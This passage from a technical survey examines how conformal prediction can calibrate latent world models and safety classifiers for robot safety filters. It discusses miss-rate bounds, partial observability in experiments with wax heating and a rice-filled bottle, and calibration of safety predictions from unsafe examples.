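The next uncertainty set is a ball around the next predicted latent state, with a radius $q_{t+1}$ taken from the errors observed so far. To choose which quantile of the errors to use, Cao and Bansal apply adaptive conformal inference. It keeps a working miss rate $\alpha_t$, which starts at the target $\alpha$ and changes after every step:

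$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t) .$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is now a step size. The radius is the $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ quantile of past errors, with a small correction for the number of errors. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.04, which tends to enlarge the next ball, and a hit raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss.

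This limits the share of misses without any assumption about the data. If $M$ of the first $T$ steps are misses, adding up the updates gives

$$\frac{M}{T} = \alpha + \frac{\alpha - \alpha_{T+1}}{\lambda T} .$$

The working rate can't fall far below zero, because at zero the radius becomes infinite and the next step cannot be a miss. With these settings, the share of misses is therefore at most $0.2 + 5/T$, or 25% over 100 steps. This limit holds without exchangeability, but the misses could still all occur together, such as in the second before an accident.

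An infinite ball is useless to a robot that searches it for the worst case, so Cao and Bansal cap the radius at a value $q_{\max}$. They calibrate the cap on whole trajectories with a rule like UNISafe's, allowing a share $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ of a trajectory's errors to exceed the cap. With the cap, the method needs the exchangeability assumption again, and its guarantee is weaker. On the real robot, they used 30 calibration trajectories and set both $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ and the tolerated share of trajectories that exceed it to 25%. Their theorem then guarantees, with probability at least 75%, that the share of steps that are misses is at most 45% plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. If the physics changes a lot, the errors may stay above the cap, and the ball cannot grow to cover them.

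The experiments give better evidence for the method than this bound does. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Ensemble disagreement stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car crashed, much as disagreement stayed low in the inaccurate rollouts that Berger and colleagues studied. The observed latent error rose as soon as the car entered the area. This enlarged the uncertainty set, so the safety filter steered away in time.

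Cao and Bansal also replayed recorded actions on a Franka robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They tested four filters in 480 runs, under normal conditions, with a sudden jerk, or with camera images delayed by ten steps. With delayed images, their adaptive filter prevented the most failures, twice as many as the next best filter. With the jerk, UNISafe also prevented many failures, because it detected that the action was unfamiliar. The adaptive filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but fast enough for the robot's 15 decisions per second.

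Like other checks made after the outcome, the method can respond too late, but it starts each run with the radius at the cap, so the first few decisions are cautious. The ball covers only the next latent state, and the filter judges the safety of everything after that with a value function trained on rollouts from the same faulty world model. Cao and Bansal state that the filter has no formal safety guarantee, and that its interventions can break exchangeability if the calibration data contain no recovery actions.

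## Whether a latent set says anything about physical facts

Latent coverage means that the set contains the encoding of the next observation, but a robot's operator wants to know about physical outcomes, such as whether a cup will fall. Latent safety systems usually use a failure classifier to connect encodings to these outcomes. A simple rule is to declare a situation safe if the classifier predicts no failure for any latent state in the conformal set.

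### From latent coverage to a physical error rate

The rule's error rate depends on three numbers:

- $\alpha$, the tolerated probability that the conformal set misses the true next encoding
- $p$, the probability that the situation is physically unsafe
- $\beta$, the classifier's miss rate, which is the share of unsafe situations whose true encoding it labels safe

Suppose the rule declares an unsafe situation safe. One possible reason is that the set missed the true encoding, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$. Otherwise the set contained the true encoding, and the classifier must have passed it along with everything else in the set. The probability of an unsafe situation whose true encoding passes is $p\beta$. Therefore

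$$P(\text{unsafe, but declared safe}) \ \le\ \alpha + p\beta .$$

Dividing by $p$ gives a bound on the share of unsafe situations that the rule lets through:

$$P(\text{declared safe} \mid \text{unsafe}) \ \le\ \frac{\alpha}{p} + \beta .$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $p = 0.01$, the first term is 5, which is above 1, so the bound gives no guarantee. The rule can also fail this badly in practice. If a cup falls in 1% of pushes and the world model always predicts that it stays, a tight set around that prediction can have 99% coverage while missing every fall, and even a perfect classifier will pass those pushes. The rule would let through at most $\alpha + \beta$ of the unsafe situations if the set's misses were unrelated to danger, but a model may well make more errors on accidents because they are rare in most training data.

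An engineer whose classifier has $\beta = 0.05$ needs $\alpha/p \le 0.05$ to guarantee that at most 10% of unsafe situations get through. With $p = 0.01$, this means $\alpha \le 0.0005$. The conformal threshold is finite only if $(n+1)\alpha \ge 1$, so the engineer needs at least 1,999 calibration cases. If only one situation in a thousand were unsafe, the minimum would be 19,999.

With $\alpha = 0.0005$, the probability that a situation is unsafe and the rule classifies it as safe is at most $0.0005 + 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.001$. If the rule classifies half of all situations as safe, at most 0.2% of the situations in that half are unsafe, compared with 1% of situations overall.

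About 20 of the 1,999 calibration cases would be unsafe. Class-conditional calibration sets the threshold from unsafe cases alone. With 19 such cases, it gives 95% coverage among unsafe cases, and the bound becomes $0.05 + \beta$ for any $p$. The engineer still has to obtain those cases, and staged accidents may not be exchangeable with real ones.

The argument also works for whole trajectories if the sets cover every step at once. Then $p$ is the probability that a trajectory contains an unsafe state, and $\beta$ is the probability that the classifier passes every state of such a trajectory.

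Conformal calibration of the latent set controls only $\alpha$. The miss rate $\beta$ depends on whether the latent state contains the relevant fact. For example, with a constant encoder, $\alpha$ can be zero, but the classifier always gives the same answer, so $\beta$ is 0 if that answer is "unsafe" and 1 if it is "safe". Since labelling everything unsafe always gives $\beta = 0$, a useful classifier also needs a low false-alarm rate.

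### When a latent state can carry the fact

In the best case, the latent state determines the physical fact. Safe and unsafe situations then never share an encoding, so there is a classifier on latent states with no misses or false alarms.

Training may not produce such a latent state even when the input contains all the necessary information. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested LeWorldModel on a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole. They passed the true physical state through invertible nonlinear layers, which lose no information, and gave the model the result. The planner solved the task with one layer or none, but not with two or three.

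A weaker condition is that the latent state summarises the history without losing anything relevant to safety. Let $h_t$ be the history of observations and actions up to time $t$, and $z_t$ its encoding. The condition has two parts:

$$P(\text{unsafe at } t \mid h_t) = \ell(z_t), \qquad P(z_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t) .$$

The latent state must give the same probability of present danger as the full history, and the same distribution over the next latent state. It follows that

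$$P(\text{unsafe at } t+1 \mid h_t, a_t) = \sum_{z'} \ell(z')\, P(z' \mid z_t, a_t) .$$

The right-hand side depends on the history only through $z_t$. Repeating the step shows that the same is true of danger at any later time under any fixed sequence of actions.

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) uses these two conditions with expected reward in place of the safety label, and calls a representation that meets them self-predictive. The paper shows that several older ideas describe the same kind of representation. One is the information state from control theory, which *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) defines as a summary sufficient for evaluating performance and predicting its own next value. Another is bisimulation, which groups histories together if they give the same reward and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities.

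A sufficient summary provides the probability of danger given the observations, which can be 50% even though the robot is either safe or unsafe. It only has to contain the information needed to predict the chosen label. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) uses this property to discard irrelevant detail, with reward as the label. But a robot rewarded only for collecting spoons could learn to ignore the cup beside them, so the engineer has to include the safety label in training.

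An engineer can also replace the classifier with a decoder that estimates a physical quantity from the latent state, and use measured values to bound the decoder's error. Suppose the decoder estimates a cup's position to within 2 cm with 99% probability, and the latent set has 95% coverage. The engineer decodes every latent state in the set and widens the resulting region by 2 cm. This region contains the cup's true position with at least 94% probability, because the two miss rates add up to at most 6%. This probability is also marginal, meaning it averages over all situations, so it would be of little use if only 1% of them were unsafe.

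Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) use this kind of bound to obtain a guarantee about physical states in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. They divide the physical state space into regions and record each trajectory's largest estimation error in each region. They then use conformal prediction to turn these errors into a bound for each region, splitting the total miss rate $\alpha$ among the regions. A worst-case calculation with these bounds gives sets that contain the entire physical trajectory with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

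They tested the method on a simulated car with a camera and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. The calculation requires known equations of motion and a known controller, so only the perception is uncertain. A latent world model also has to learn the motion, so an engineer would need a separate bound on the error in the learned motion.

### Two physical states with the same images

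No encoder can recover a fact that its inputs do not reveal. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot holding an opaque bottle that is either empty or filled with rice. While the bottle is upright, the camera images look the same in both cases, so the latent state is the same. If a classifier labels this latent state "filled" with probability $r$, it misses a share $1-r$ of the filled bottles and raises a false alarm for a share $r$ of the empty ones. The two rates always add up to 1, as they would for random guessing.

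There is a similar limit when the images differ only slightly. Let $f$ be the false-alarm rate, and let $P_S$ and $P_U$ be the distributions of latent states in safe and unsafe situations. The classifier passes a share $1-f$ of safe states and $\beta$ of unsafe ones. The difference between these shares cannot exceed the total variation distance between the distributions, so

$$\beta + f \ \ge\ 1 - \text{TV}(P_S, P_U) .$$

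An encoder cannot make this distance larger than it is for the raw observations, so a larger model or more training data cannot overcome a limit that comes from the sensors.

Latent coverage does not reveal this problem, because the next image of a bottle held still is easy to predict whatever the bottle contains.

Exact Bayesian updating does not help either. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) proves that it gives two hidden states equal probability after any history if both produce every observation with the same probability and are equally likely to follow any earlier state. The bottle is slightly different because its contents never change, so Bayes' rule keeps the odds of filled against empty at their starting value until an observation distinguishes the two.

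Some facts, such as how fast a pole is swinging, are hidden in a single image but not in a sequence. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider reduced LeWorldModel's context from three frames to one, its velocity decoding error rose from about 10% to 130% of the error of a decoder trained on shuffled velocities. For the bottle, the robot would need another sensor or an action that reveals the contents, such as a small tilt.

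### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

Kim and colleagues distinguish two problems caused by missing information. In an estimation gap, the observations do not show whether the robot is violating a safety constraint now. In a prediction gap, the observations show a failure once it happens but give too little information to predict it.

An estimation gap raises $\beta$ or the false-alarm rate, or both. A prediction gap can leave both low for real encodings, but it makes the conformal set large. Suppose half the bottles are filled, every tilt of a filled bottle causes a spill, and the latent set has 95% coverage. Even if all the misses involve filled bottles, the set includes the spill for at least 90% of filled bottles. Empty bottles look the same in the images before the tilt, so their sets include a spill equally often. The rule therefore rejects at least 90% of harmless tilts, even with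 a perfect classifier.

To study an estimation gap, Kim and colleagues had a Franka robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay at or below 72°C. They trained a Dreamer model on 180 recordings of a person using the arm to lift the pan, with labels from an infrared camera. A latent safety filter then had to override a controller that kept the pan on the hotplate.

With only ordinary camera images, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. When it also had infrared images, it lifted the pan every time.

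For the prediction gap, they recorded 650 pouring and tilting motions, half with an empty bottle, and trained a model similar to DINO-WM. A motion counted as a failure if more than five grains of rice visibly spilled. Some versions of the model also received readings from a touch sensor on the robot's finger.

Their first diagnostic measures how much an observation reveals about the present safety label. The label $Y$ has entropy $H(Y)$, a measure of uncertainty, and observing $X$ removes an amount

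$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) .$$

This quantity, the mutual information, is hard to compute exactly. Kim and colleagues instead train a linear classifier on the world model's encoding of the observation. Subtracting the classifier's average log loss from $H(Y)$ gives a lower bound on $I(Y;X)$, up to sampling error. The table shows this estimate as a share of $H(Y)$. The last column, calculated from the balanced accuracy, gives the sum of the classifier's miss and false-alarm rates, which would be 100% for random guessing.

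| Task and sensor | Share of label entropy | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Misses plus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, camera | 0.221 | 87.0% | 62.6% | 75% |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 96.9% | 98.3% | 3% |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 98.8% | 2% |
| Rice, camera | 0.962 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 2% |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 83.8% | 68.7% | 63% |
| Rice, both | 0.968 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 2% |

Accuracy greatly overstates how well the camera detects overheating, since always answering "safe" is also highly accurate when overheating is rare. The wax estimates are rough because only four of the 40 trajectories were left for evaluation. A linear classifier can also miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

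For rice, the camera shows almost everything about whether a spill has happened, so this diagnostic does not detect the prediction gap. Kim and colleagues therefore also give the world model three frames, have it predict 16 steps without new images, and compare the predicted safety labels with the real ones. Even this test showed little difference overall, with an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.988 for the camera alone and 0.991 for the camera with touch.

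The robot tilted a filled bottle in 50 trials. In more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, the camera-only model had predicted a spill probability below 20%. The model with touch made this mistake once. Aggregate accuracy on recorded data can therefore hide failures when predictions matter most.

In the wax task, the 16-step test also suggests why the camera-only filter failed. From the reported outcomes, the two models missed similar shares of unsafe cases, about 18% for the camera-only model and 20% for the model with infrared. But the camera-only model wrongly predicted danger in 17% of safe cases, against 0.4% for the model with infrared. In one example, it predicted overheating while the robot was lifting the pan off the heat. Such predictions give a filter little basis for choosing to lift the pan. The bound $\alpha + p\beta$ covers failure to recognise danger, not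 the choice of a wrong response.

A simulation in the same paper shows how a controller can exploit the difference between a vehicle's physical state and what the images show. The vehicle heats up inside a hot region and becomes unsafe above a certain temperature, but ordinary images show the damage only after it leaves. The filter trained on these images learned to keep the vehicle in the hot region, where the images would never show a failure. The filter with infrared images drove the vehicle out in time.

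With the camera-only latent state, only about 5% of unsafe test states had been labelled safe. This low error rate did not protect the vehicle, probably because the filter steered it toward the states where overheating doesn't show in the images. Like coverage, $\beta$ is an average over a particular set of situations, so it can change when a new policy chooses the actions.

Labels based on what people can see have a similar weakness. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a model whose internal representation may encode that something has gone wrong while the camera images look normal to a human. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem for wax by taking labels from infrared images.

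### What training keeps

A latent state can also lack a fact that the sensors do reveal. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, studied this in PokeWorld, a simulation where a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and contact stiffness. They trained world models on 4,000 episodes, froze them, and fitted a linear probe to predict each property from the latent state. They scored the probe by $R^2$, the share of variation it explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

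For stiffness, the result depended on what the model was trained to predict. A model that received touch readings but was trained to predict only its own future latent states scored −0.01. A model that received only images but also had to predict touch scored 0.43, and one with touch as both an input and a target scored 0.50. For comparison, a network trained to estimate stiffness directly from the sensor data reached 0.78. Stiffness hardly affects how an object moves, so information about it barely reduces the error in predicting future latent states. Stiffness has a much larger effect on the peak force at contact.

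Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in recordings of a real robot. When the encoder received force readings, the current force could be recovered from the latent state of an untrained network with an $R^2$ of 0.91. After training on latent prediction alone, the score fell to −0.16. When the model was also trained to predict the robot's pose and force, the score was 0.88. Adding a sensor is therefore not enough if the training objective doesn't require the latent state to retain its readings.

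*Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) reports a similar effect for the orientation of a robot's gripper. Orientation estimates read from LeWorldModel's latent state had a correlation of at most 0.11 with the true values. The correlation was 0.50 for the frozen DINOv2 encoder and 0.98 for a model trained with the robot's physical state as an additional target.

A property that a probe can read may still have little influence on predictions. In PokeWorld, additional training targets raised the probe's $R^2$ for mass from 0.10 to 0.48, but the predicted effect of a push varied with mass only 23% as much as in the simulator. In another test, drag could be read almost perfectly from a model's latent state, yet the model wrongly predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

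Both properties matter for a latent set. If a classifier can read the fact from real encodings, $\beta$ can be low. If the model also uses the fact correctly in its predictions, its errors and the conformal set will both be smaller. A probe on real encodings tests only the first property. PokeWorld is two-dimensional and its models have only about five million parameters, so larger models may retain more without special targets.

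### Does a latent space need a physical meaning?

Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, argue that verification in an uninterpretable latent space gives no guarantee about the physical world. They call a world model physically interpretable if some map $\nu$ turns latent states into physical variables, such as positions and velocities, and

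$$\nu(\text{dyn}(z)) = \text{dyn}_{\text{phys}}(\nu(z)) .$$

Here $\text{dyn}$ is the learned dynamics, and $\text{dyn}_{\text{phys}}$ is the real physics. Predicting in the latent space and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then applying the real physics. If this held exactly, translating a predicted latent trajectory would give the real physical trajectory.

No learned model is likely to satisfy the equation exactly. Peper and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the gap between a world model and the real world is still an open problem. A conformal bound on the difference between the two sides of the equation would help, but calibrating it requires recordings with known physical states.

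To bring models closer to this definition, they recommend that engineers:

- separate the physical variables from other features in the latent space
- train the latent state to change predictably when, for example, an object shifts in the image
- use whatever physical labels are available, including rough ones
- split the decoder into smaller parts, so that verification software can handle each one

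Peper and colleagues tested these ideas on two simple simulations, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The first three ideas generally reduced errors in predicted physical states, although the second had less effect on Cart Pole. Splitting the decoder reduced its size by 28% for Cart Pole and 78% for Lunar Lander. Peper and colleagues describe the image quality as comparable, but the mean squared error rose by 81% for Cart Pole and 63% for Lunar Lander.

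An obvious objection to this approach is that labels take effort to collect. *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (2024) reduces that effort by aligning latent states with distributions of physical values instead of exact measurements.

Labels would be unnecessary if physical variables emerged from prediction alone. The theorem in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* gives conditions for recovering the true variables up to a rotation. In the paper's experiments with a simulated arm, recovery worked when the data came from random exploration but failed when the arm was pursuing goals, as most working robots do. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) notes that the theorem concerns pairs of observations and does not establish that the model has learned the effects of actions.

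*DSReg* (2026) aims to separate physical variables that are mixed together in the latent coordinates. Separating them is useful for an engineer who wants to inspect a set, but less important for a failure classifier, which can learn to undo the mixing.

The opposing view is that a robot needs only the information relevant to its task. The theory of sufficient summaries supports this. Ni and colleagues show that a latent state able to predict reward and its own future is enough for choosing the best actions, even if it cannot predict the next image.

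It can also be hard to list the right physical variables. In one example from Seo and Bajcsy, a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula, and the result depends on the egg's mass and the amount of oil. Their safety filter works entirely in a learned latent space, and it reduced the failure rate on a real robot from 44% to 13%. A robot using Kim and colleagues' infrared filter lifted the wax pan in all 20 trials, although the filter had no explicit physical model of heat.

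But success at a task does not show that a model's predictions are accurate. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a latent world model faithful if different physical states always have different encodings and the model's latent predictions match the encodings of what really happens next. They measure the second property by how much of the variation in real encodings the rollouts explain.

TD-MPC2, an agent that learns its world model partly from reward, solved the cart-and-pole task from images, but after ten steps its rollouts explained only 29.6% of the variation. LeWorldModel's rollouts explained 96.7%, yet its planner scored 151 points, compared with 757 when it received the physical state directly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present these results as counterexamples from simple, deterministic tasks and do not claim that all latent world models behave this way.

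A trained policy can succeed despite poor rollouts because it can correct its course with each new image. A safety check that relies on those rollouts can't correct itself this way, so its conformal sets must be large enough to cover the errors, and its classifier must still detect danger.

For $\beta$ to be low in such a check, the latent state only has to separate safe situations from unsafe ones. It does not have to be fully interpretable in physical terms, so a reliable temperature label may be enough for the wax. But a latent space trained to detect overheating may contain no information about spills, so an engineer who adds a new safety constraint has to measure $\beta$ again and may have to retrain the encoder.

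## Calibrating the safety prediction directly

An engineer who only needs to know whether a robot will stay safe can calibrate that prediction alone, without a guarantee on the rest of the predicted future. The prediction can be a probability, such as a 90% chance that a car stays on the track, which is calibrated if it matches how often the robot stays safe. It can also be a warning, which is calibrated if it comes before at least a chosen share of accidents.

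### From images to a chance of safety

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, August 2025) uses a robot's recent images and actions to predict the chance that the robot will be safe a given number of steps later. The robot's controller stays fixed, so the prediction does not have to consider alternative actions.

The composite predictors encode the images, then use a forecaster to predict future latent states and an evaluator to assess whether those states are safe. Monolithic predictors assess safety from the images without a forecast.

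In the first of three tasks, a simulated racing car is safe while it is on the track. In the second, a simulated pole on a cart is safe within 6 degrees of vertical. The third uses a Donkey Car, a small physical car with a camera, which is safe while it stays in the right-hand lane.

The table compares a monolithic image network with the composite predictor that did best on the racing car. "Misses" is the share of unsafe situations labelled safe. The last column gives the composite predictor's expected calibration error after the correction described below. This error is the average gap between the predicted chance of safety and the observed share of safe cases.

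| Task | Steps ahead | Monolithic: F1 / misses | Composite: F1 / misses | Composite: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 88.0% / 27.3% | 94.6% / 18.2% | 0.0008 |
| | 120 | 79.5% / 39.5% | 89.4% / 27.0% | 0.0032 |
| | 180 | 73.8% / 54.1% | 79.0% / 35.7% | 0.0002 |
| Cart and pole | 10 | 99.7% / 8.4% | 98.7% / 3.6% | 0.0026 |
| | 20 | 94.5% / 28.4% | 93.8% / 24.9% | 0.0082 |
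| | 30 | 95.2% / 34.4% | 88.2% / 28.3% | 0.0111 |
| Donkey Car | 30 | 89.0% / 26.4% | 88.2% / 32.1% | 0.0038 |
| | 60 | 83.7% / 37.2% | 83.7% / 34.7% | 0.0739 |
| | 90 | 77.2% / 42.8% | 77.2% / 41.9% | 0.1455 |

In every task, the predictors miss unsafe situations much more often as the horizon grows. The evidence is mixed for Mao and colleagues' conclusion that composite predictors do better over long horizons. On the racing car at 180 steps, the other three composite predictors had lower F1 scores than their monolithic counterparts but missed fewer unsafe situations.

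Predicting safety is difficult partly because the evaluator learned from real images but has to judge forecast ones. On the racing car, an image evaluator missed 0.4% of unsafe cases in normal images and 52.8% in strongly distorted forecasts. Mao and colleagues reduced the miss rate on distorted forecasts to 7.1% by adjusting the evaluator to each forecast. Their method makes altered copies of the forecast image and trains the evaluator for one step towards a confident answer that is consistent across the copies. This needs no labels, but it rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. On the cart and pole, the miss rate fell only from 21.5% to 16.7%.

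### What the probability interval covers

The raw scores are often overconfident, so Mao and colleagues first fit a curve that converts them to probabilities. They then calculate a margin of error:

1. Sort held-out cases by predicted chance of safety and split them into bins of equal size.
2. Draw $N$ cases from one bin at random, with replacement. Compute the gap $|q - p|$ between their average predicted chance $q$ and the share $p$ that stayed safe.
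3. Repeat the draw $M$ times and take the $\lceil (M+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest gap as the bin's margin $c$.

A new prediction $g$ in that bin gets the interval from $g-c$ to $g+c$. The theorem states that one more random draw of $N$ cases from the same bin satisfies

$$P\big(|q-p| \le c\big) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

The theorem bounds an average over the bin. Suppose every prediction in a bin is 80%, but half the situations are always safe and the other half are safe 60% of the time. The average gap is zero, but every prediction is off by 20 percentage points. The paper's stated aim is an interval for the chance of safety given one particular image history, which the theorem does not provide. Barber's impossibility result, described earlier, rules out a useful interval of that kind without further assumptions.

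The guarantee is also relative to the held-out cases already in the bin, as Mao and colleagues note. Suppose a bin has 20 cases, all predicted at 95%, and all 20 stayed safe. Every draw has a gap of 0.05, so the interval runs from 90% to 100% however many draws the engineer makes. A true rate of 87% is outside this interval, but it would produce 20 safe cases in a row about 6% of the time. This matters less with large bins. The racing car had 60,000 held-out cases for this step, so with ten bins the standard error of each bin's safe share would be below 0.007 if the cases were independent.

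In tests with a 95% target, the margins covered the measured gaps 96.2% of the time for the racing car, 96.1% for the cart and pole and 98.5% for the Donkey Car. The average margins were 0.092, 0.041 and 0.063, respectively, so a 90% prediction for the racing car typically means a range of roughly 81% to 99%.

The follow-up study *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the Donkey Car with darkened or blurred images, disturbed steering and throttle, or delayed processing. The predictor's average AUROC fell from 0.944 in normal driving to between 0.676 and 0.774 under these conditions. For predictions 50 steps ahead in darkness, it was 0.547, barely better than chance.

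Their remedy uses a world model's image reconstruction error, along with signs of unusual dynamics, to reduce confidence:

$$\tilde p = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(p)}{T}\right), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

$T$ grows as the input looks less familiar. With $T = 3$, a predicted 95% chance of safety becomes 73%. The method also averages predictions over altered copies of the image. Its calibration error averaged 0.116 under the four disturbances, compared with 0.184 for the best existing method. The method has no finite-sample guarantee, and moving a probability towards 50% does not help the predictor tell safe situations from unsafe ones.

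### A threshold set by unsafe examples alone

Nath and colleagues calibrate the failure classifier that their planner applies to latent states. The classifier gives each latent state $z$ a score $c(z)$, which is positive if the state looks safe. They set aside images that violate the safety rule and compute a nonconformity score for each:

$$r = \max\big(0,\ c(z)\big) .$$

The score is zero if the classifier already recognises the violation. The threshold $\eta$ is the usual conformal quantile of these scores for a tolerated miss rate $\delta$. The planner accepts a state only if $c(z) \ge \eta$.

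With 19 unsafe examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores. If that is 1.3, the planner rejects every state scoring below 1.3, even if the classifier leans towards "safe". A new unsafe state that is exchangeable with the 19 has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring above all of them, so the classifier misses it with probability at most 5%.

This guarantee, like the class-conditional coverage described earlier, holds however rare accidents are, whereas ordinary calibration limits only the error rate over safe and unsafe cases together. Calibrating on unsafe examples limits $\beta$ to $\delta$ in the earlier bound $\alpha + p\beta$ on undetected danger.

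That limit applies only to unsafe states like those in the calibration set. Nath and colleagues created theirs by sampling arrangements in a simulator, rendering them as images and labelling them with a geometric rule. For the cube task, a gripper height above 9 cm is a violation, and the sampled cube heights run from 2 to 30 cm. If the violating heights were spread evenly from 9 to 30 cm, only about 5% would be between 9 and 10 cm. A classifier could miss all of these and still meet a 5% target, even though a planner trying to stay just below 9 cm would be most likely to commit violations in that range.

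Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) had already calibrated on unsafe cases in robotics in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, for driver warnings and robotic grasping. They show that a miss rate of $\epsilon$ requires about $1/\epsilon$ unsafe examples, and recommend about $1.5/\epsilon$ in practice, or roughly 30 for a 5% target. They also prove that with $T$ unsafe examples, a method that uses only the order of the scores must raise false alarms in at least a share $1-(T+1)\epsilon$ of safe situations, which is half of them for nine examples and a 5% target.

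These small numbers are possible because the guarantee averages over calibration sets. If the scores are independent and the threshold is the largest of $n$ unsafe scores, the actual miss rate exceeds $\epsilon$ with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With 19 examples, the miss rate has a 38% chance of exceeding 5% and a 14% chance of exceeding 10%. An engineer who wants to be 95% confident of a miss rate below 5% needs 59 examples.

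Safe examples are still useful. In a quadcopter experiment with 25 unsafe trajectories, *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) found that adding safe trajectories made false alarms less frequent while preserving the guarantee on misses.

### Training with a sensor the robot will not have

Ordinary images barely reveal the temperature of wax, so Kim and colleagues trained a world model to reconstruct both ordinary and infrared images from ordinary images alone. The robot then needs no infrared camera after training.

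This cannot add information to the ordinary images. A linear classifier on the new model's encodings recovered 15% of the safety label's entropy, less than the 22% for the original model, which was trained on ordinary images alone. But the new model was better at predicting the consequences of actions. Its F1 score for safety over 16 predicted steps was 0.943, compared with 0.899 for the original model and 0.986 for the model that also received infrared images. With the safety filter built on the new model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, compared with three for the original model's filter.

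The filter that used infrared only during training timed its interventions poorly. The wax counts as overheated above 0.75 on the infrared brightness scale. The filter with infrared input intervened at an average of 0.695 (standard deviation 0.073), while the filter without it intervened at an average of 0.522 (standard deviation 0.208). The filter without infrared input had learned that lifting the pan helps, but it could not measure the temperature, so it often intervened well before it needed to.

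### Calibrating when to intervene

For the opaque bottle that may or may not contain rice, Kim and colleagues left the world model unchanged and calibrated the threshold for stopping the robot. Before each movement, the model predicts the highest spill probability along the proposed sequence of actions. The robot moves only if that probability is below the threshold.

The threshold was set using 50 action sequences that had caused spills, with a target miss rate of 12%. The conformal rule selects the sixth-lowest of the 50 predicted probabilities, so the prediction for a new spill-causing sequence has a $6/51$, or 11.8%, chance of falling below it. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with a touch sensor and 0.02 for the camera-only model, which had given some real spills very low probabilities.

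In 50 trials with a filled bottle, each model let the robot spill rice seven times, or 14%, close to the target. With an empty bottle, the robot stopped needlessly in 82% of trials using the camera alone and in 40% using touch as well. The camera-only model's miss and false-alarm rates add up to 96%, close to the 100% that random stopping would give. Calibration therefore made the camera-only robot safer almost entirely by making it stop most of the time, whether the bottle was full or empty.

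Repeated checks probably add to the needless stops. The robot checks a new action sequence several times during a pour, and one high prediction ends the trial, but the threshold is set using one sequence per spill.

### Comparison with sets of future states

The rice threshold accounts for errors in the world model and the classifier together, because the calibration scores come from predicted futures. Nath and colleagues calibrate their classifier on real encodings, so they also need a conformal set for the world model's error. That set has to cover errors irrelevant to the safety rule, such as a wrongly predicted lamp brightness when the rule is about spills.

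Calibrating a latent set requires no safety labels. Nath and colleagues used between 80,000 and 200,000 recorded transitions per task to fit and calibrate theirs. However, the set cannot indicate danger without a classifier, which needs labels for training. Calibrating outcomes directly requires a label for each calibration case. Mao and colleagues needed 5 to 10 hours to label more than 10,000 Donkey Car images. In the follow-up, an overhead camera supplied the labels automatically by tracking a coloured marker on the car.

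Ordinary calibration of a latent set needed at least 1,999 cases in the earlier example, where 1% of situations were unsafe. A warning calibrated on unsafe cases needs only 19 of them for a 5% miss rate, but collecting 19 at that frequency would take about 1,900 recordings. This method therefore needs far fewer recordings only if the engineer can produce representative unsafe cases on purpose, as Kim and colleagues did by training a controller to spill.

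Latent sets are easier to reuse for a new safety rule than direct safety predictions. The world model's error bound stays the same, so the engineer only has to train and calibrate another classifier, provided the latent state contains the relevant information. With direct prediction, the engineer has to collect new outcome labels and recalibrate the whole chain, although a composite predictor can keep its forecaster.

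Smaller changes to the safety requirement may need only recalibration. *AnySafe* (2025) defines danger by similarity to a chosen latent state and recalibrates a threshold when the user wants to keep a different distance from that state. In *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, Iqbal and Kumar (2026) studied damaged legged robots choosing between routes in simulation. When the tolerated risk changed, they recalibrated the planner's safety margin and kept the same outcome predictions.

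Neither approach guarantees a miss rate for a hazard that nobody has labelled. A spill predictor, for example, may give no warning when a person reaches into the scene. With a latent set, the next encoding may fall outside the set, which would at least show that something unexpected has happened.

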